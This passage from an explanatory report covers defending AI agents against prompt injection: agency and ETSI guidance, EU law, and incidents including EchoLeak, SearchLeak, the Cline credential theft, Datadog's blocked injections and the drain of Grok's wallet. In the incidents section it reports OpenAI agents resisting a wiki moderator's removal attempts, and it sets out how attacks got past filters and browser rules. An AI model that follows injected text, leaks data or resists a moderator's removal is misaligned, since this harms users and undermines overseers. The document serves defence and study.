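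The six agencies go further and recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around filters, monitors and human approval. But they acknowledge that the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so they consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A company can still use tests to find faults and compare versions, but a good result doesn't justify removing the limits on what the assistant can do.

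### Choosing defaults and releasing in steps

Many customers never change a product's settings, so its defaults determine how much protection they get. The six agencies recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person, and that a system keep some functions working when others fail. Letting the email assistant draft but not send messages while its filter is down would follow this advice. Google's choice to let unchecked text through when Model Armor is unreachable fits poorly with it.

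The agencies also recommend starting with limited access and increasing it gradually. The email assistant might first summarise mail for a few volunteers, then draft replies, and later send messages to approved recipients after the user confirms them. Before each step, the team should write down which results would justify it and which would lead them to reverse it. These results could include how often the assistant proposed a forbidden call, how many drafts users corrected and how well the assistant resisted new attacks.

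A trial is more useful for finding ordinary mistakes and rules that block legitimate work than for proving that the assistant is secure. Even if the trial passes without a security incident, an attacker may not have noticed the assistant yet.

### Monitoring the assistant in use

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. An operator could therefore comply with the standard without anyone checking the logs for evidence of an attack in progress. Operators can close this gap by deciding who reads the alerts and how quickly.

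Staff need to know what normal activity looks like to recognise an attack. If the assistant usually sends five messages a day and suddenly sends 200, a count will reveal the problem. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include everything the model reads and writes.

The six agencies also recommend monitoring the agent's internal reasoning, memory and permission changes. They advise using several independent monitors and preventing agents from writing to the logs, so that a hijacked agent can't hide what it has done. They concede that these logs can become so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

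To limit the private correspondence in the logs, the company could record the tool, recipient and result of every call, but keep the full text only when a check flags something. Investigators would then have less evidence if an attack passed every check.

### Responding to an incident

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) starts its approach to incident response from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It therefore evaluates whether people can observe what an AI system is doing and contain it when something goes wrong.

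ETSI requires a plan for managing incidents, another for recovery and a published way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Mascellino reports that the NCSC advises organisations to name someone responsible for an agent's operations and to be able to halt the agent immediately. Halting it may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model.

If an injection hijacked the email assistant, staff would first revoke its access to the mailbox and preserve the logs. They would then find out what it had read and sent, and warn anyone who had received a false message. They could restore a deleted file from a backup but couldn't retrieve a bank statement the assistant had emailed to an attacker, which is a good reason to control the send tool more strictly than tools whose effects staff can reverse.

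In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. The guidance, which refers to AI as "super intelligence", is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, although the practices "may also apply to deployers". In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in those tests.

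The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. The hijacking of an email assistant would therefore not normally count as a control incident, though it could still be a conventional cybersecurity incident.

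Much of the advice is useful whether an incident comes from an attacker or the model's own mistake. The agencies recommend staff drills, infrastructure that can enforce planned responses automatically, and a check that containment works before an agent resumes. In the first minutes, staff may not know which of the two caused a strange email, so the same shutdown procedure should work for both.

When a company retires a system, ETSI requires it to securely delete applicable data and configuration details. For the assistant, staff would need to delete any stored index of the user's mail, and should cancel its credentials so that nobody can use them later.

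### How the official advice ranks filters

The six agencies recommend filters for prompt injection, along with checks wherever information enters or leaves the system. But they write that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks, and they treat filtering as one of several overlapping layers. They write much more about permissions, identity, monitoring and human approval.

David C is more sceptical and tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He prefers suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. Security teams and the managers responsible for the risk also need to know that some risk will remain whatever product they buy.

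According to Mascellino, the NCSC warned in August against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them or they may be too weak for higher-risk uses. An external firewall would add protection that doesn't depend on the model's maker, but David C's warning still applies.

ETSI requires checks and "sanitisation" of data and inputs, and defines sanitisation as removing errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. A company could use an AI firewall to help meet this requirement, though ETSI does not specifically require one. The company would still have to limit permissions, test the system and plan for incidents.

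This ranking is consistent with the adaptive test results. A company that can afford only a filter or a redesign of the send tool's permissions would follow the guidance more closely by choosing the redesign.

### Dividing responsibility between maker and customer

ETSI distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy and maintain it. If a software company builds the email assistant and a law firm installs it for its staff, the company is the developer and the law firm is the operator. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff is both. The table lists some of the duties in the standard, with "should" marking recommendations.

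| Subject | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the developer can't resolve | Tell the operator | Tell users |
| Testing | Test before release; should share findings | Test before deployment |
| Security updates | Provide them where possible | Deliver them to users |
| Model updates | Should help the operator evaluate changes | Tell users beforehand |
| Records | Keep an audit trail of the design; should log prompt changes | Log system and user actions |
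| Limits and likely failures | Give the operator the necessary information | Explain them to users |

Developers can't currently resolve the threat of prompt injection, so those following the standard have to tell their customers about it. Advertising that a filter stops all injections would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

Telling users about a risk does not let them control it. An employee at the law firm can't change the assistant's permissions or see which emails contain hidden text. CISA's original principle therefore still matters, because the maker can restrict the send tool once for every customer. Otherwise, each customer would have to discover and solve the problem.

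The operator also has some influence before it buys. Heaton suggests asking a supplier what level of network access the agent has, whose identity it uses, what it logs and how to turn it off. The answers could go into the contract, where they would be easier to enforce than a general promise of security.

### What is voluntary and what the law requires

The guidance from the six agencies, the NCSC and the US agencies is voluntary. A company generally has to follow ETSI's standard only if it has promised to, for instance in a contract, although the standard's frequent use of "shall" can make it look like law. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard, but adoption does not make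 it compulsory.

Two EU laws impose duties. The AI Act covers AI systems according to their use, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Already applies |
| AI Act: rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Their providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
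| AI Act: rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Their providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main security requirements | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems had been due to apply that August, according to the National Law Review. The delay also covers the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay will give Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

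An assistant that forwards plumbers' quotes probably isn't high-risk under the Act. But high-risk uses include some in employment, education and credit assessment, so an assistant that ranks job applications arriving by email might qualify. A company that adds such a feature could take on new legal duties without changing the underlying model.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to CISA's idea of secure design. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists enforcing secure-by-design principles among the Act's main aims. The Act makes manufacturers responsible for security from planning through to maintenance, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Compliant products will carry the CE mark, and some products especially important for security may need an outside assessment before sale.

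McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes the Act as covering a broad category of software and hardware products. An email assistant sold as an app in the EU would probably be covered.

Manufacturers must submit their reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. It is less clear when a prompt injection would require a report. If attackers used a missing permission check in the assistant, the maker could identify and repair a specific vulnerability. If the model followed instructions in a malicious email, the cause would be a weakness common to language models, and the maker might argue that its product had no separate vulnerability. Even then, an attack that exposed many mailboxes could be a severe incident.

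ETSI notes that anyone in the AI supply chain may also have obligations under data protection law, which matters for an assistant that reads other people's letters.

### Whether following the guidance reduces breaches

There is little direct evidence that organisations following this guidance have fewer breaches. Neither ETSI's standard nor the six agencies' guidance gives breach rates for organisations that do and don't follow its recommendations. The advice rests mainly on experience with other software and on tests of individual controls, such as the experiments in which separating the planner from untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks.

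An incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in a test, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. ICAEW adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. A single case can't establish that, and approval fatigue is a reason to doubt it.

David C writes that a decade of compromises through SQL injection led to better defaults and approaches, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. But developers had parameterised queries to rely on, and without an equivalent for language models, secure design may not bring the same improvement.

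It would be difficult to fairly compare breach rates between companies that follow the guidance and those that don't. Companies that follow it probably also have larger security teams, so a lower breach rate might have several causes. Some victims also never discover that an assistant leaked their data. The reports that manufacturers must now file in the EU could eventually help if they record which safeguards each product had.

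## What incidents in deployed products show

Nobody has reliable breach rates for AI products, but vendors and researchers have described some individual cases in detail. The five cases below include flaws that researchers found before attackers did, attacks that failed, and attacks that reached users or their money. One dates from 2025 and the others from the first half of 2026.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. It can read any email or file its user can open. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak private data. The user didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked when the user later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while answering. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record of the flaw, rates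 its severity 9.3 out of 10.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that got past three layers that should have stopped it: a classifier that checked incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule, called a content security policy, that limited which sites the answers could load content from. The link filter and the browser rule were ordinary code, so deterministic controls can also fail if their rules leave a gap.

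Copilot could not send email by itself. The data would have leaked when the program displaying Copilot's answer loaded content from the web. A company that lets its email assistant draft messages but not send them can therefore still leak data this way, so it also needs to control what the assistant's final answer can load.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers about four months later, in May. The two companies published the details in June. Microsoft had no evidence that an attacker had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was real-world only in that it worked on a product in use. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it an extended version of leaks already found in a dozen products. He attributes these leaks to the "lethal trifecta",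 the same mix of private data, outside text and outgoing connections that Heaton warned about.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips some kinds of links and images from outside messages. It also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change is closer to secure design, because a message that Copilot never reads can't mislead it. But Copilot may then miss information the user wants, such as a plumber's quote.

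### SearchLeak and later leaks

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which required the victim to click one link. Varonis says on the Cloud Security Alliance's website that an attacker could then reach the victim's mailbox, calendar and stored files. According to TechRadar, the attack combined three weaknesses that did little harm separately: a prompt injection, a fault in how Copilot displayed its answers and a way around the content security policy. EchoLeak had also got around that policy, so Microsoft's earlier fix probably blocked one way around it and left others open.

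Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that nobody had exploited the flaw, that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and that customers did not need to do anything. It does not disclose what Microsoft changed. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also found no reports of active exploitation, but advised administrators to reassess who can access what in Microsoft 365. Doing so would also limit future leaks, because Copilot can search only what its user can open.

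More leaks followed in August. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers another chain of Copilot flaws that Varonis found and Microsoft fixed on its servers. Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed a flaw in its Rovo assistant that could leak company data through a single link. But xAI's Grok was still leaking data in August through a flaw the company had known about since June, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails* (2026).

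### Cline: a flaw that reached users

Cline makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 it set up a Claude-based bot to sort the bug reports and requests posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the bot could run shell commands while reading it.

Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the bot could read the code on GitHub and edit reports, but not change the code. But it shared temporary storage with the process that published Cline's software, and that process had the publishing credentials. A stranger who hijacked the bot could therefore reach those credentials through the shared storage.

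The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and the management page they checked didn't list the exposed one. On February 17, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

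An attacker used a token to publish a version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without asking them. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which isn't quite the same as 4,000 machines. Cline says that nobody took user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. The harm was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to publish, since they could have used the same token to distribute much more harmful software.

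Cline's account doesn't establish how the attacker got the token. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker found Khan's demonstration before Khan announced it and used the prompt injection flaw to steal the credentials.

Cline's plugin for JetBrains programming tools was never at risk, because it had its own repository and credentials, which the bot could not have reached. The credentials for Cline's VS Code extension were not separated this way, but staff replaced them successfully on February 9, and Cline found no unauthorised versions of the extension. Cline wrote that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and has since said that any future bots will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using shared storage in publishing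 and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular run of its publishing software.

### Datadog: two injections that failed

Ten days after the unauthorised Cline release, an attacker tried something similar on Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. On GitHub, the attacker claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. Datadog's bot for assigning incoming reports to teams was built with the same Claude component as Cline's. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two reports containing injections meant to make the bot alter labels and files. The bot detected both and continued with its task.

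The injections referred to defensive instructions in the bot's system prompt, so the attacker had adapted them to this target. But two refusals are weak evidence that a model resists injection. Hamsen and colleagues cite a test in which an attacker had a 21.7% chance of success within 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6. The bot's limited permissions are more reassuring. Datadog concluded that even an attacker who ran code through the bot could not have reached sensitive secrets or added anything to the product's code.

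The same attacker did break into another Datadog repository that morning, through an ordinary programming error that didn't involve a language model. Datadog's own detector, which uses language models to review proposed code changes, raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious submission. By then the attacker's command had run and failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch. Datadog's permission rules limited what the attacker could do before staff responded. The attacker could not alter the main code, and no secrets were exposed.

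Some other targets of the campaign did worse. Pillar Security reports that the attacker compromised the software pipeline of Aqua Security's Trivy, stole credentials, and then published a malicious extension aimed at developers' coding assistants. In another project, Claude Code refused a prompt injection within 82 seconds. Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it ran, but Datadog's bot also stopped one.

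### Grok's wallet: money lost

On May 4, 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to move money from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok's account on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". The attacker got Grok to post a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out.

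The transfer was worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet*, a news digest and a weaker source, reports that the attacker later returned 80% of the funds.

Bankr's software treated Grok's public replies as instructions from the wallet's owner, although anyone on X could influence those replies. The attacker had also been able to switch on the wallet's full transfer powers from outside. This is an example of the confused deputy problem David C describes. A limit on transfers to new recipients, or a requirement that a person approve large ones, could have stopped the payment whatever text had prompted Grok's reply.

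### How the vendors repaired their products

The table compares the four cases other than Grok's wallet.

| Case | What failed | What held | Known harm | Published repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Injection classifier, link filter, browser rule | None of the three layers | None | Filters some links and images; can exclude outside messages |
| SearchLeak | Handling of links and answers, browser rule | No layer named | None | Not disclosed |
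| Cline | Shell access, shared storage, replacement of the npm token | Separate credentials for the JetBrains plugin | About 4,000 unauthorised downloads | Removed the bot; restricted future bots and credentials |
| Datadog | An ordinary programming error | The model's refusals, limits on permissions | A harmless change on a side branch | Corrected the error |

Cline's fix was the only one that mainly removed permissions. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak with a filter and an option to restrict what Copilot reads, and Datadog's fix was unrelated to prompt injection. The published descriptions of the fixes don't mention retraining a detector or requiring a user's approval.

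This count can't show which kind of repair vendors prefer. Cline's bot ran in a public repository, so anyone could see that it was gone. But Microsoft can retrain a classifier or block an outgoing connection on its own servers without telling anyone, and may have done both.

The repairs also depend on what each product is for. Sorting bug reports was a convenience that Cline could give up, but Copilot would be of little use without access to its user's mail. For such a product, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal data, basing access on where a message came from and tightening the content security policy. They also recommend better filters as one measure among several.

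### Incidents without a prompt injection

News reports often group these cases with others that involve AI but not prompt injection. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted its moderator's attempts to remove them. No attacker directed the agents, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect. A limit on how often agents could post would have helped regardless of the cause.

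An attacker who has taken over an engineer's account can also misuse an internal AI tool without prompt injection, by giving it instructions directly. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports on the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials linked to the affected engineers. The theft should count as prompt injection only if there is evidence that planted text changed what the tool did.

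Prompt injections can also come from legitimate companies. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop prompting AI agents for their operating instructions and data from users' computers, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used these prompts to combat abuse of its service. An agent that trusts every established supplier would be exposed to such injections, and a list of approved websites might well include Alibaba Cloud.

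### What incident reports leave out

Most published cases come from researchers looking for flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Researchers have much more reason to publish striking successes than failed attempts. Companies seldom publish attacks they blocked. Datadog's account is an exception, but Datadog sells security products. Published incidents therefore make defences look worse than they are, by an unknown amount.

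Some successful attacks are probably missing too. When a vendor reports no known exploitation, it may not have noticed any. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim of EchoLeak would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Theft of that kind could go unreported, whereas anyone could see the transfer from Grok's wallet.

Records of the same flaw can conflict. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies SearchLeak as having directly caused harm, while Microsoft records no exploitation. TechRadar gave the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10, but Microsoft's record gives it a base score of 6.5 and labels it "critical". Anyone counting incidents from such databases should check the vendor's record first.

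Vendors' counts of blocked attacks don't show how well their filters work. If a company announces that its filter blocked a million injections, customers still don't know how many got through or how many of the million were harmless. The number of harmless ones could be very large, since most of the classifier's alarms in the year-long browser deployment were apparently false. The count of blocked attacks also rises when a filter starts raising more false alarms.

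Google tried to measure attacks directly by searching monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model evaluated the matches, and people then reviewed the results. Most early matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude.

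Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

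Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that earlier research mostly demonstrated attacks in controlled settings, which left their real-world impact unclear. Searching the web for injections can only partly fill that gap, because finding one on a page doesn't show whether any agent obeyed it. Google's search also missed most social media, where the attack on Grok's wallet took place, and private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would arrive.
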